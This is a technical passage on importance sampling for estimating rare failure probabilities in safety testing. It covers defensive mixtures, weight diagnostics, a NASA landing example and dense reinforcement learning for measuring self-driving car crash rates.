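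It may seem simpler to build the mixture into the policy and choose between $p$ and $q_\theta$ at every time step. The estimate remains unbiased, but the limit then applies to each step's ratio, and the ratios multiply:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid s_t)}{\varepsilon\,p(x_t\mid s_t) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q_\theta(x_t\mid s_t)} \le \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{T}.$$

For a 20-step pendulum run with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this limit is about $10^{26}$, which is too large to offer any protection. Mixing at each step may still help the policy explore, and a tester can do that inside $q_\theta$ while also mixing whole runs.

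Whole-run mixing gives two guarantees about the mean squared result, the part of the variance that depends on the proposal:

$$\mathbb{E}[I\,w^2] \le \frac{\mu}{\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[I\,w^2] \le \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\!\left[I\,\frac{p^2}{q_\theta^2}\right].$$

The left-hand bound means that, for a rare failure, the estimate is at least about as good as plain Monte Carlo with $\varepsilon N$ runs. It also rules out the infinite variance that a proposal with thin tails can cause. The right-hand bound means that, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the mean squared result is at most 11% higher than with the trained proposal alone.

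Hesterberg generally uses a nominal share between 0.1 and 0.5, and suggests smaller values for estimating a small probability accurately. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 when estimating how often language models get simple maths problems wrong. The share usually made little difference, but in the case where importance sampling reduced the number of model calls most, it did so by a factor of 156 with a share of 0.1 and 83 with a share of 0.5.

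A defensive mixture helps little with a missed mode. In the two-mode example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises the probability of the second mode from $10^{-7}$ to about $1.1\times10^{-6}$ per run. An experiment of 50,000 runs would still miss it 95% of the time and give an estimate of about half the true failure probability. When the mode does appear, the estimate is about 10 times too high, compared with 100 times without the mixture. These overestimates are also about ten times as frequent, and the typical estimate barely changes.

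The limit on the weights does make rigorous guarantees possible. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with confidence $1-\beta$ for any number of independent runs from a fixed mixture. It adds two margins to the estimate. One depends on the measured spread of the weighted results, and the other is

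$$\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3\,\varepsilon\,(N-1)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, this second margin alone is 0.0017, or about 88 times the pendulum's failure probability with continuous torques. Seeing no failures in 50,000 plain Monte Carlo runs would give a bound of 0.00006. The margin is so large because it must cover failures that the sample missed, since the proposal may not have found every mode. Importance sampling is therefore little help to a tester who wants this kind of guarantee for very rare failures.

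### A wrong nominal distribution

If $p$ misstates how often disturbances occur in real operation, even a perfect estimate of $\mu$ gives the wrong failure rate, and no weighting scheme can reveal the error. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) want to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, who have about 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles. This comparison depends heavily on $p$.

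The probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to the assumed distribution of disturbances. In the one-step example, if the real standard deviation of the disturbance is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is $1.4\times10^{-4}$, more than four times the original figure. If it is 0.9, the probability is about seven times lower than the original. Failures that need several unlikely events are similarly sensitive. If testers estimate an event's frequency from ten recorded cases, that frequency is uncertain by about 32%, and the rate of crashes that need two such events is uncertain by roughly 60%. Running more simulations to reduce the sampling error from 5% to 1% would then barely reduce the total uncertainty.

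Fortunately, checking a different nominal distribution $p'$ usually requires no new simulations. The runs came from the proposal, so only the numerator of the weight changes:

$$w'(\tau) = w(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p'(x_t\mid s_t)}{p(x_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The tester multiplies each failing run's stored weight by this correction and averages again. In the three-push example, raising the push probability from 0.1 to 0.12 multiplies the weight of a two-push run by $1.2^2 \times 0.88/0.9 \approx 1.41$ and that of a three-push run by $1.2^3 \approx 1.73$. The expected estimate rises from 0.028 to 0.0397, which is the exact failure probability when the push probability is 0.12. Hesterberg notes that one simulation can be reused for many target distributions in this way.

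This requires the states and disturbances of every failing run. PG-AIS and SPAIS store only a score and a weight for the final estimate, so an implementer should save the states and disturbances too. With full records, the tester can also choose a $p'$ that includes correlations between successive gusts, which the original $p$ ignored, because $p'$ only has to assign a probability to the recorded sequence.

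The proof's condition now applies to $p'$. The proposal must be able to produce every failing run that $p'$ allows, and the estimate is precise only if the proposal produces those likely under $p'$ reasonably often. In the one-step example with the proposal centred on 4.12, changing the nominal standard deviation to 1.1 gives a relative variance of about 3.6, slightly lower than before. If the standard deviation is greater than $\sqrt{2}$, the variance is infinite. A defensive mixture built from $p$ doesn't prevent this, because its limit of $1/\varepsilon$ applies to weights computed with $p$. If testers know several plausible nominal distributions, they can give each a share of the mixture before drawing the final runs, which limits the weights under all of them. But if $p$ leaves out a kind of disturbance, such as a sensor fault that the simulator cannot produce, the stored runs contain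 no information about it, and testers have to extend the simulator and run it again.

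## Checking an estimate before reporting it

An importance-sampling estimate can be half the true value and still have a small measured error, so testers and reviewers need more evidence than the estimate and its error bar. The tester should first freeze the proposals and draw a fixed number of new runs, which rules out the stopping and mixture biases described in the previous section. This does not address uneven weights or missed failure modes, which need the checks below.

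| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error and interval | Too few runs, if the weights are fairly even | Heavy weights that have not turned up yet |
| Largest weight's share of the total | An estimate that depends on one or two runs | The same |
| Effective sample size | Uneven weights | The same |
| Pareto $k$ | Infinite or nearly infinite variance | A heavy tail that begins beyond the sampled runs |
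| Monte Carlo at a lower threshold | Coding errors, and missed modes that also cause near misses | Problems that appear only when failures are very rare |
| $N$ nominal runs at the real threshold | Missed modes with probability above about $3/N$ | Rarer modes |
| Retraining from several seeds | Modes that only some of the proposals found | Modes that none of them found |

If the proposal never visited a failure mode, the tester cannot detect that mode from any statistic computed on the proposal's runs, and needs nominal runs or runs from other proposals.

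### The standard error and the ±30% rule

Let $Z_i$ be the weight of run $i$ if it failed and zero if it was safe. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of the $Z_i$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Z_i-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, $\hat\mu \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$ is a 90% confidence interval. Let $V$ be the relative variance of a single run, so that the relative standard error is $\sqrt{V/N}$. For the interval to be ±30% of the true value,

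$$1.645\sqrt{V/N} = 0.3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \left(\frac{1.645}{0.3}\right)^2 V \approx 30\,V .$$

For plain Monte Carlo, $V$ is about $1/\mu$, so the tester needs about $30/\mu$ runs, enough to expect 30 failures. That is 1.5 million runs for the pendulum. In the one-step example, where failure means $x > 4$, the proposal with the lowest variance has $V = 4.47$ and needs about 134 runs.

Arief and colleagues use a more conservative formula that does not assume a normal distribution. It requires $V/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs to ensure a less than $\delta$ chance that the relative error exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is $111\,V$ runs, nearly four times as many as with the normal assumption.

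Both formulas use the true $V$, but the tester has only an estimate of it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that relying on such an estimate can go badly wrong. They prove that a tester who keeps adding runs until the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance will very probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. Their limit is about $2\times10^{303}$ runs for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But they also give a small example in which the proposal tosses 100 fair coins and the target is 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws, even where the actual error was large.

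### Checking the weights

The remaining checks on the proposal's own runs measure how evenly the total is spread over the failing runs. They should use the $Z_i$, with safe runs counted as zero. Much importance-sampling software instead uses the weights of all runs, because it was written for problems in which every sample contributes to the estimate. In the one-step example, the mean squared weight over all runs is about 24 million for the best proposal, and nearly all of it comes from safe runs, which add nothing to the estimate. A check based on those weights would reject this proposal even though it is very good.

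The simplest check is to divide the largest $Z_i$ by the sum of all the $Z_i$. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging this share over repeated batches and accepting a sample size once the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They also give an example where the check fails, in which the proposal picks one of a million boxes at random but the target puts half its probability on a single box. Until that box is drawn, all the weights are equal and the largest share is as small as it can be, so the sample can pass even though it has missed half the target's probability.

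The effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i Z_i\big)^2}{\sum_i Z_i^2}.$$

If all failures have the same weight, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of failures. Otherwise it is smaller, and can be read as the equivalent number of equally weighted failures. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how $N_{\text{eff}}$ is related to the $\chi^2$-divergence, another measure of the distance between target and proposal. With $q^*$ as the target, this divergence equals $V$, and $N/N_{\text{eff}}$ estimates $1+V$.

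Because $(\text{SE}/\hat\mu)^2 \approx 1/N_{\text{eff}} - 1/N$, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is not independent evidence but a restatement of the standard error in a form that is easier to judge. When $V$ is large, the ±30% rule amounts to requiring an effective sample size of 30. The largest share lies between $1/N_{\text{eff}}$ and $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, so a reviewer can bracket it even when a paper gives only the estimate and its standard error.

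Pareto $k$ is a diagnostic meant to detect the risk of large weights that have not yet appeared in the sample. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights in a sample of $S$. They use the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt{S}$ weights. The shape parameter $k$ measures how slowly the tail thins out. The variance is finite if $k < \tfrac12$, and the mean if $k < 1$. In their experiments, importance sampling was very stable when the fitted $k$ was below $\tfrac13$ and unreliable when it was above 0.7. Small samples need a stricter limit, which *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) sets at $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, up to a maximum of 0.7. The limit is 0.5 for 100 weights and 0.67 for 1,000.

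Values of $k$ between 0.5 and 0.7 are acceptable only because Vehtari and colleagues also smooth the largest weights, replacing them with values from the fitted curve. Smoothing introduces some bias, as capping does, so a failure test that keeps the original weights should aim for $k$ below 0.5. For quantities that can be zero, they multiply each weight by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, where $h$ is the quantity being averaged. For a failure indicator, that factor is 1 for safe runs and 1.41 for failures, so the fit still includes the irrelevant weights from safe runs. Fitting $k$ to the failing runs alone is better.

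Even then, the fit can miss the problem it is meant to detect. For example, the one-step proposal has infinite variance after training shrinks its width to 0.22. The true value of $k$ is one minus the squared width, or 0.95. In 1,000 runs about 850 fail, so the fit uses the 88 largest weights. Nearly all of these come from values of $x$ just above 4, where the weights are moderate. The dangerous weights start at about $x = 4.87$, which the proposal exceeds only once or twice in 1,000 runs, so the fitted $k$ would probably look harmless.

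### Why the required sample grows exponentially

Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved the result cited earlier, that the number of runs needed grows like the exponential of the divergence. To see why, let $R = q^*(\tau)/q_\theta(\tau)$ be how many times likelier a failure from real operation is under the ideal proposal than under the trained one. If $R$ is typically about 1,000, the trained proposal produces ordinary failures about a thousand times less often than the ideal one, so it needs at least around 1,000 runs to have a fair chance of sampling them. The average of $\log R$ over real failures is the forward divergence $L$, so a typical $R$, and therefore the number of runs needed, is around $e^L$.

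Their theorem makes this precise in both directions. With $N = e^{L+t}$ runs,

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat\mu}{\mu}-1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\log R > L + t/2\big)},$$

and with only $N = e^{L-t}$ runs, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(\hat\mu \ge (1-\delta)\mu\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr\big(\log R \le L - t/2\big)}{1-\delta},$$

where the probabilities of $R$ are over real failures. If $t$ is large compared with the usual spread of $\log R$, both right-hand sides are small. The lower bound is the more worrying for safety, because it means that an estimate from too few runs will probably be too low, whereas ordinary noise would make it too high about as often.

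For example, the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is $1.5\times10^{-17}$, and plain Monte Carlo needs on the order of $1/\mu$, or $7\times10^{16}$, runs. If the proposal's coins land heads 90% of the time, $L$ is about 1.65 and $e^L$ is about 5. (The 2015 paper uses this example but prints a probability near $10^{-45}$ and a sample size near $10^{28}$. Both must be slips, since no possible event in 100 fair tosses has a probability below $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$.)

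Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as failures get rarer, $\hat\mu/\mu$ converges to 1 if and only if $R/N$ goes to zero for nearly all real failures. Since $R = w/\mu$ for a failing run, $R/N$ equals $w/(N\mu)$, which is the amount the run would add to the estimate if sampled, as a fraction of $\mu$. The condition therefore resembles the largest-share check, but it applies to real failures whether or not the proposal has sampled them. In the two-mode example from the previous section, $R/N$ is 100 for half of real failures, even though the weights of the sampled failures look perfect.

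Beh and colleagues also prove that a proposal must produce many failures for the estimate to converge, but that this condition is not sufficient. A high failure rate, such as the 97% that Lipkis and Agogino report for a policy attacking a small-drone collision-avoidance system, therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

### Is variance the right measure?

Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that a variance standard can be too strict, and the role of $R$ helps to explain why. The usual standard calls a proposal efficient if its relative variance grows more slowly than any power of $1/\mu$ as failures become rarer. They propose "probabilistic efficiency", which is based directly on how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth when the sample size also grows that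 slowly.

In one test, a ten-step random walk fails if it ever rises above a limit. It can first cross the limit at any step, but is most likely to do so in the last few. The test compared a proposal aimed only at the most likely crossing with a mixture aimed at all ten, using 10,000 runs each. For a failure probability near $10^{-7}$, the simple proposal gave $(9.15 \pm 0.52) \times 10^{-8}$ and the mixture gave $(9.23 \pm 1.12) \times 10^{-8}$. The simple proposal's interval was about half as wide, even though that proposal fails the variance standard.

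Bai and colleagues then let the walk fail in either direction. The simple proposal, still aimed upwards, gave $(3.18 \pm 0.18) \times 10^{-4}$, and a mixture covering both directions gave $(6.15 \pm 0.47) \times 10^{-4}$. The simple proposal's estimate was about half the true value, despite its narrower interval. Under their definition it is still "weakly" efficient, because it has the right order of magnitude. That may be enough for ranking designs whose failure rates are far apart, but a tester who has to show that a car meets a safety limit can't accept an unnoticed factor of two. Bai and colleagues say the older criteria are safer wherever the tester can find all the important regions.

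Beh and colleagues study a normal proposal whose mean and width are fitted to the real failures, like the one-step proposal of width 0.22. As failures get rarer, its divergence settles at about 0.42, so a typical good estimate need not take more runs. But the weights have such heavy tails that Beh and colleagues conjecture Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work. A large variance therefore gives a tester reason to look further, but a small measured variance is only weak evidence that the estimate is good.

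### Checks that use other runs

The most useful check is to compare the importance-sampling estimate with plain Monte Carlo at a lower threshold, where failures are common enough to count. This needs no new runs from the proposal, because the tester can apply the lower threshold to the stored scores and weights. If the code omits a factor from the weight or uses the wrong mixture formula, the two estimates will usually disagree.

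Repeating the estimate at a lower failure threshold can also expose a missed mode. Suppose failure means $x > 4$ or $x < -4$, and the proposal covers only the positive side. With the threshold lowered to 3, the true probability is 0.0027, which about 37,000 nominal runs can measure to within 10%. The proposal gives about 0.00135, half the true value. Its relative variance on the side it covers is only 6 at this threshold, so a few hundred runs are enough to make the discrepancy obvious. The check won't reveal a mode that has no milder version, such as a sensor fault that either never occurs or leads straight to a crash.

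Nominal runs at the real threshold can catch such a mode if it is not too rare. If failures have probability $\mu$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ runs is $(1-\mu)^N \approx e^{-N\mu}$. This falls to 5% when $N\mu = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so a tester who sees no failures can state with 95% confidence that $\mu$ is below $3/N$. Lipkis and Agogino suggest an independent upper limit like this for importance-sampling studies, but one of their two formulas is far too loose for rare events. For 50,000 runs without a failure, it gives a limit of 0.011, while $3/N$ gives 0.00006. Their other formula is Bayesian and gives about $1.9/N$.

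By the same arithmetic, a missed failure mode of probability $m$ has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in $3/m$ nominal runs, a tenth of the number needed to measure its probability to ±30%. When a nominal run fails, the tester should compute its weight under the frozen proposal. A weight that is large compared with $N\hat\mu$ means that the proposal covers this kind of failure poorly.

Retraining from several random seeds takes less computation when simulations are slow, but comparing only the estimates can mislead. If each proposal learns to topple the pendulum in just one direction, left or right at random, the estimates will agree closely, but all will be half the true probability. The tester should therefore also take the failing runs with the most weight under one proposal and compute their weights under another. If these are near or above $N\hat\mu$, the other proposal has missed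 that kind of failure. With five seeds, there is only a 1 in 16 chance that all five proposals learn the same direction. The tester can then freeze a mixture of all the proposals and draw the final runs from it.

Arief and colleagues warn that underestimation is extremely hard to detect, so some of their methods estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead. These methods use a trained classifier to draw a boundary that should enclose every failure, and estimate the probability of everything inside it. The bound relies on the strong assumption that making the disturbances larger never turns a failing run into a safe one.

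### A landing test with a known answer

Lipkis and Agogino, at NASA's Ames Research Center, tested their method on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A small aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind. It starts at a random sideways distance from the centre line, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of ten gusts moves it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. It fails if it reaches the runway more than 1 unit off-centre, on either side. The aircraft makes no attempt to correct its path, so the final offset is a sum of independent normal numbers, with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 10\times0.03^2} \approx 0.138$. The failure probability is therefore

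$$\mu = 2\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{0.138}\right) \approx 4.023\times10^{-13},$$

where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is again the chance that a standard normal number exceeds $z$.

The policy was trained by adaptive stress testing. Its reward at each step was the log-probability of the gust it chose plus a term for moving the aircraft closer to failure, with a bonus for an actual failure. Training used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy network alongside networks that predict future reward, and took 25,000 simulated landings. For any position, the finished policy gives the most likely gust that still leads to failure, so it pushes the aircraft further towards whichever side it is already on.

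To turn this into a proposal, they added the policy's gust to an ordinary random one at each step, but with a 5% chance of using the ordinary gust alone. Because the mixing happens at every step, the weight over ten steps is bounded only by $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$. From 10 million new runs, they estimated a failure probability of $3.253\times10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.378\times10^{-13}$.

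The estimate is 19% too low, which is impressive for such a rare event. Plain Monte Carlo would need about $7\times10^{13}$ runs for ±30%. But the standard error is 42% of the estimate, so the effective sample size is only 5.6. Ten million runs were worth fewer than six equally weighted failures, and the heaviest run must have supplied between 18% and 42% of the total. (The digits 1.378 also match the spread of the final offset, 0.1378. This may be chance, but a copying error would undermine these figures.)

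With so few effective failures, a symmetric interval is unreliable, mainly because the estimates are skewed. Most samples lack the heaviest weights, so the estimate and its standard error are both too small, and the interval tends to end below the true value. The interval can also include impossible values, since three standard errors either side of the estimate run from below zero to $7.4\times10^{-13}$. A normal curve with these values puts only about 1% of its probability below zero, although Lipkis and Agogino interpret the interval as a nearly 50% chance that the failure probability is arbitrarily low. An interval on a logarithmic scale at least stays positive and leaves more room above the estimate. At 90% confidence, it runs from 1.6 to 6.5 times $10^{-13}$, compared with 1.0 to 5.5 times $10^{-13}$ for the symmetric interval.

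Neither interval is wide enough, because the published algorithm draws each starting position from its nominal distribution and lets the policy control only the gusts. In real failures the aircraft typically starts about 0.54 off-centre, which is more than five standard deviations. Ten million draws would contain, on average, fewer than one start at least that far from the centre, yet such starts account for about half of the failure probability. Even if the policy sampled the gusts perfectly, the relative variance of a single run would be about $10^8$. The true standard error is therefore at least $1.3\times10^{-12}$, which is three times the failure probability and nine times the reported standard error, so the estimate was accurate partly by luck.

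A comparison at a lower threshold would probably not have exposed this. If failure meant landing 0.4 off-centre, which happens about once in 270 landings, the starting positions would contribute a relative variance of only about 20. Nominal runs would not have helped either, since 10 million runs without a failure show only that $\mu$ is below $3\times10^{-7}$. The warning sign was the effective sample size of 5.6. Treating the starting position as one more disturbance, and including its probability ratio in the weight, fixes the problem.

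Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained policies consistently underestimated the failure probability. An unfinished policy pushes too weakly or towards too few kinds of failure, so many real failures are rare under it and most samples contain too few of them. In the one-step example, a proposal whose mean has only reached 1 produces a failure once in 740 runs, so about half of all 500-run estimates would be zero. Lipkis and Agogino therefore advise checking whether training has converged, however the final sample looks.

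## A full-scale case: the crash rate of a self-driving car

The landing test involves one aircraft and ten gusts. A car on a busy highway shares the road with many drivers who constantly make new choices, almost none of which lead to a crash. Liu and Feng call this combination of rare events and many variables the "curse of rarity". It leaves most training data with very little information about crashes. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because there are fewer crashes to learn from.

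In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used dense deep reinforcement learning (D2RL) to train a network to control the traffic around a self-driving car so that crashes became common. They then used importance weights to recover the natural crash rate. They tested driving models in simulation and a real car on two tracks.

The nominal distribution is a traffic model fitted to driving data from two University of Michigan programmes. Every 0.1 seconds, it gives each surrounding vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side. A run is a drive of fixed length, and it counts as a failure if the tested car crashes.

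### What the network controls

If a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles, it would have $33^8$, or about 1.4 trillion, combinations to choose from at each step, and the importance weight would be multiplied by eight varying likelihood ratios ten times a second. The group's earlier paper, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), avoids this problem by making only sparse changes to natural traffic, and showed that such changes can greatly reduce the test miles needed. Every vehicle behaves naturally until a critical moment, when the tester makes one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre.

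A criticality score picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the score of manoeuvre $u$ in state $s$ as

$$V(u, s) = p(u \mid s)\,\Pr(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

The crash probability comes from a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the tested car. Dividing each score by the vehicle's total gives the ideal policy derived earlier, except that the surrogate's crash probability replaces the true $v$.

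The 2021 method used such a model and hand-made rules to decide how much to interfere, whereas in D2RL the network learns how much to interfere. Its only output is $\varepsilon_t$, the probability that the most critical vehicle makes its adversarial manoeuvre at step $t$. That vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining $1-\varepsilon_t$ in their natural proportions, and all other vehicles drive naturally.

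Natural behaviour has a ratio of 1, so only critical moments change the weight. If the adversarial manoeuvre has natural probability $p_a$, a critical moment multiplies the weight by

$$\frac{p_a}{\varepsilon_t}\ \text{ if the vehicle makes it, and}\quad \frac{1-p_a}{1-\varepsilon_t}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

In the basic highway test, 99.78% of time steps were uncritical, which removes nearly all the factors that would otherwise compound.

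The remaining factors can still inflate the weight. Suppose $p_a = 0.0001$ and the network sets $\varepsilon_t = 0.5$ at 20 critical moments in a row. The weight roughly doubles each time the vehicle does not make the manoeuvre, so a crash caused by a manoeuvre only at the last moment has a weight of about 100. If the network had interfered only at that moment, the weight would be 0.0002. The network therefore has to learn when to interfere as well as how strongly.

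Feng and colleagues keep $\varepsilon_t$ between 0.001 and 0.999, so every natural manoeuvre stays possible and the estimate is unbiased whatever the network learns. Under sparse control, the network can influence only one vehicle at a time, so a crash that needs two drivers to do something unusual at the same instant stays almost as rare as in natural traffic.

### A reward built from the variance

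The network's objective is the variance of the estimate, which depends on the proposal only through $\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[I\,w_\theta^2]$. Feng and colleagues rewrite this as an average over runs from a separate data-collecting policy $q_b$:

$$\int \frac{I(\tau)\,p(\tau)^2}{q_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{q_b}\big[I(\tau)\,w_\theta(\tau)\,w_b(\tau)\big], \qquad w_\theta = \frac{p}{q_\theta},\quad w_b = \frac{p}{q_b}.$$

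Each run's reward is therefore $-I\,w_\theta\,w_b$, which is zero for a safe run and negative for a crash. It needs no hand-designed terms for near misses or risky behaviour.

A reward of this form looks like the sign trap described earlier, since crashes bring only penalties. The Methods section gives the policy gradient only in its general form, without substituting this reward, but the training settings show how the method avoids the trap. Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and the action that PPO chooses is the number $\varepsilon_t$, not the manoeuvre. During training, PPO draws $\varepsilon_t$ from a distribution $\pi_\theta(\varepsilon_t \mid s_t)$. The simulator ignores this number when it moves the vehicles, because the data-collecting policy decides whether the manoeuvre happens. The drawn numbers matter only at the end of the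 run, when they determine $w_\theta$. Once they are known, the reward no longer contains $\theta$, so the score-function identity gives the correct gradient of the average reward:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[I(\tau)\,w_\theta(\tau)\,w_b(\tau)\sum_{t\ \text{critical}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\varepsilon_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

For example, suppose $p_a = 0.0001$, the data-collecting policy makes the manoeuvre with probability 0.01, and a crash follows. Then $w_b = 0.01$. The reward would be $-10^{-5}$ if PPO had drawn $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$, and $-2\times10^{-6}$ if it had drawn 0.5. The penalty is smaller when $\varepsilon_t$ is larger, so training raises $\varepsilon_t$. Crashes in which the vehicle did not make the manoeuvre at that moment push $\varepsilon_t$ down, because a large $\varepsilon_t$ raises their weight.

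### Why a fixed policy collects the data

The data-collecting policy never changes, and at every critical moment it makes the adversarial manoeuvre with probability 0.01. Feng and colleagues report that training is not sensitive to this number, and that 0.05 or 0.1 would also work.

Their Theorem 2 describes the best possible data-collecting policy, the one that estimates the objective with the least variance:

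$$q_b^*(\tau) \propto \frac{q^*(\tau)^2}{q_\theta(\tau)}.$$

This follows from the basic rule of importance sampling, that the best distribution for estimating an integral is proportional to the size of the integrand. The integrand here is $I\,p^2/q_\theta$, and $q^*$ is proportional to $I\,p$. Suppose two kinds of crash are equally common in reality, but the current proposal produces one of them 100 times more often. The best data collector would produce the neglected kind 100 times more often. The proposal is thus a poor data collector early in training and becomes the best one only when it reaches $q^*$. A constant 0.01 is not optimal either, but it keeps sampling kinds of crash that the network neglects.

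Feng and colleagues also tried collecting data with the policy they were training. The resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though the share of runs that crashed rose sharply during training. Their explanation is that this policy never finds crashes it has already missed, and can learn to avoid sampling those that are hard to evaluate. The best possible reward is zero, and a crash that never appears in the training data does not lower the reward.

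Clipping probably makes hiding more attractive. To keep updates stable, they rescale the rewards and clip them to between −100 and 100. Take the same manoeuvre with $p_a = 0.0001$, and suppose clipping treats every squared weight above $10^{-6}$ as $10^{-6}$. If the policy being trained collects the data, the average penalty is the probability of a crash times its clipped squared weight:

| $\varepsilon_t$ | True average penalty | Average penalty after clipping |
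|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ | $1.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.001 | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-9}$ |

Almost never making the manoeuvre is the worst choice in the table, but clipping makes it look like the best. With a fixed data collector, the crash follows 1% of visits to this state whatever the network does, so there is no advantage in making the manoeuvre rare.

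### Dropping the uncritical moments

PPO uses a learned control baseline, so safe runs, which supply nearly all the steps, add noise to the gradient. D2RL deletes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes behind it. D2RL removes the 28 uncritical steps in between, so the penalty or reward passes directly from the second manoeuvre to the first.

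A state is uncritical if the choice of action there does not affect the expected outcome. Such a state contributes zero to the gradient on average, for the same reason that subtracting a control baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. By Theorem 1, deleting uncritical states therefore does not change the mean of the gradient estimate and cannot raise its variance.

To say how far the variance falls, the theorem needs a further assumption, that squared gradient contributions are on average as large in critical states as elsewhere. Let $G$ be the contribution of one step, $m$ its average and $\rho$ the share of steps that are critical. Then

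$$\operatorname{Var}[G_{\text{dense}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[G^2] - m^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[G^2] - m^2\big) = \rho\operatorname{Var}[G].$$

If 99.3% of steps are uncritical, the variance falls by at least 99.3%. Feng and colleagues defend the assumption behind this bound only for early training, when the networks are still random and no state stands out. If critical states later had squared contributions ten times larger than the rest, deleting the uncritical steps would still remove about 93% of the variance.

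D2RL was tested on a crash-finding task without importance weights. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car on a three-lane highway and received a reward of 20 for each crash. D2RL dropped 80.5% of runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in, while the same algorithm trained on every step failed to learn. This difference in learning was observed in the experiment, but the 99.3% cut in variance was calculated from Theorem 1.

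Liu and Feng warn that training only on crashes, though simpler, may not work, because estimating the gradient accurately also requires data from near misses. They add that part of a crash run may also be uninformative if nothing dangerous happens until late in the drive.

### When a critical moment goes unnoticed

In practice, nobody knows exactly which states are critical, so the method uses the criticality score to identify them. Marking a harmless state as critical makes training a little noisier. Missing a critical state is worse, because the gradient loses that state's contribution and all vehicles behave naturally there during the test, so the crashes that start from it stay as rare as on the road. The score is meant to overestimate the chance of a crash within about a second, which makes such misses less likely, but it still depends on the surrogate model.

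As with any neglected failure mode, the estimate stays unbiased but is usually too low. Suppose a tenth of all crashes in the basic highway test start from missed states. The overall crash rate in that test is $1.58\times10^{-7}$ per run, so a set of 91,000 runs has about a 0.14% chance of including one of these crashes. Nearly every set of that size would give an estimate about 10% too low.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*, showed a failure of this kind with the earlier formula-based method. They tested one driving model using a more cautious one as the surrogate. The estimate did not converge to the crash rate from plain simulation, probably because the cautious surrogate would have avoided crashes that the tested model could not.

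### Results in simulation

In the basic test, a simulated driving model drove the tested car for 400 metres on a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million plain simulations and 3.15 million with the trained traffic. Crashes occurred in 0.32% of the runs with trained traffic, about 20,000 times the natural rate. Reaching ±30% precision took 91,000 runs on average with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million for plain testing.

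Those 91,000 runs contain about 290 crashes, but reaching ±30% corresponds to an effective sample size of about 30. The weights therefore vary widely, with a standard deviation roughly three times their mean. Sparse control kept the weights usable, but the proposal could still be improved.

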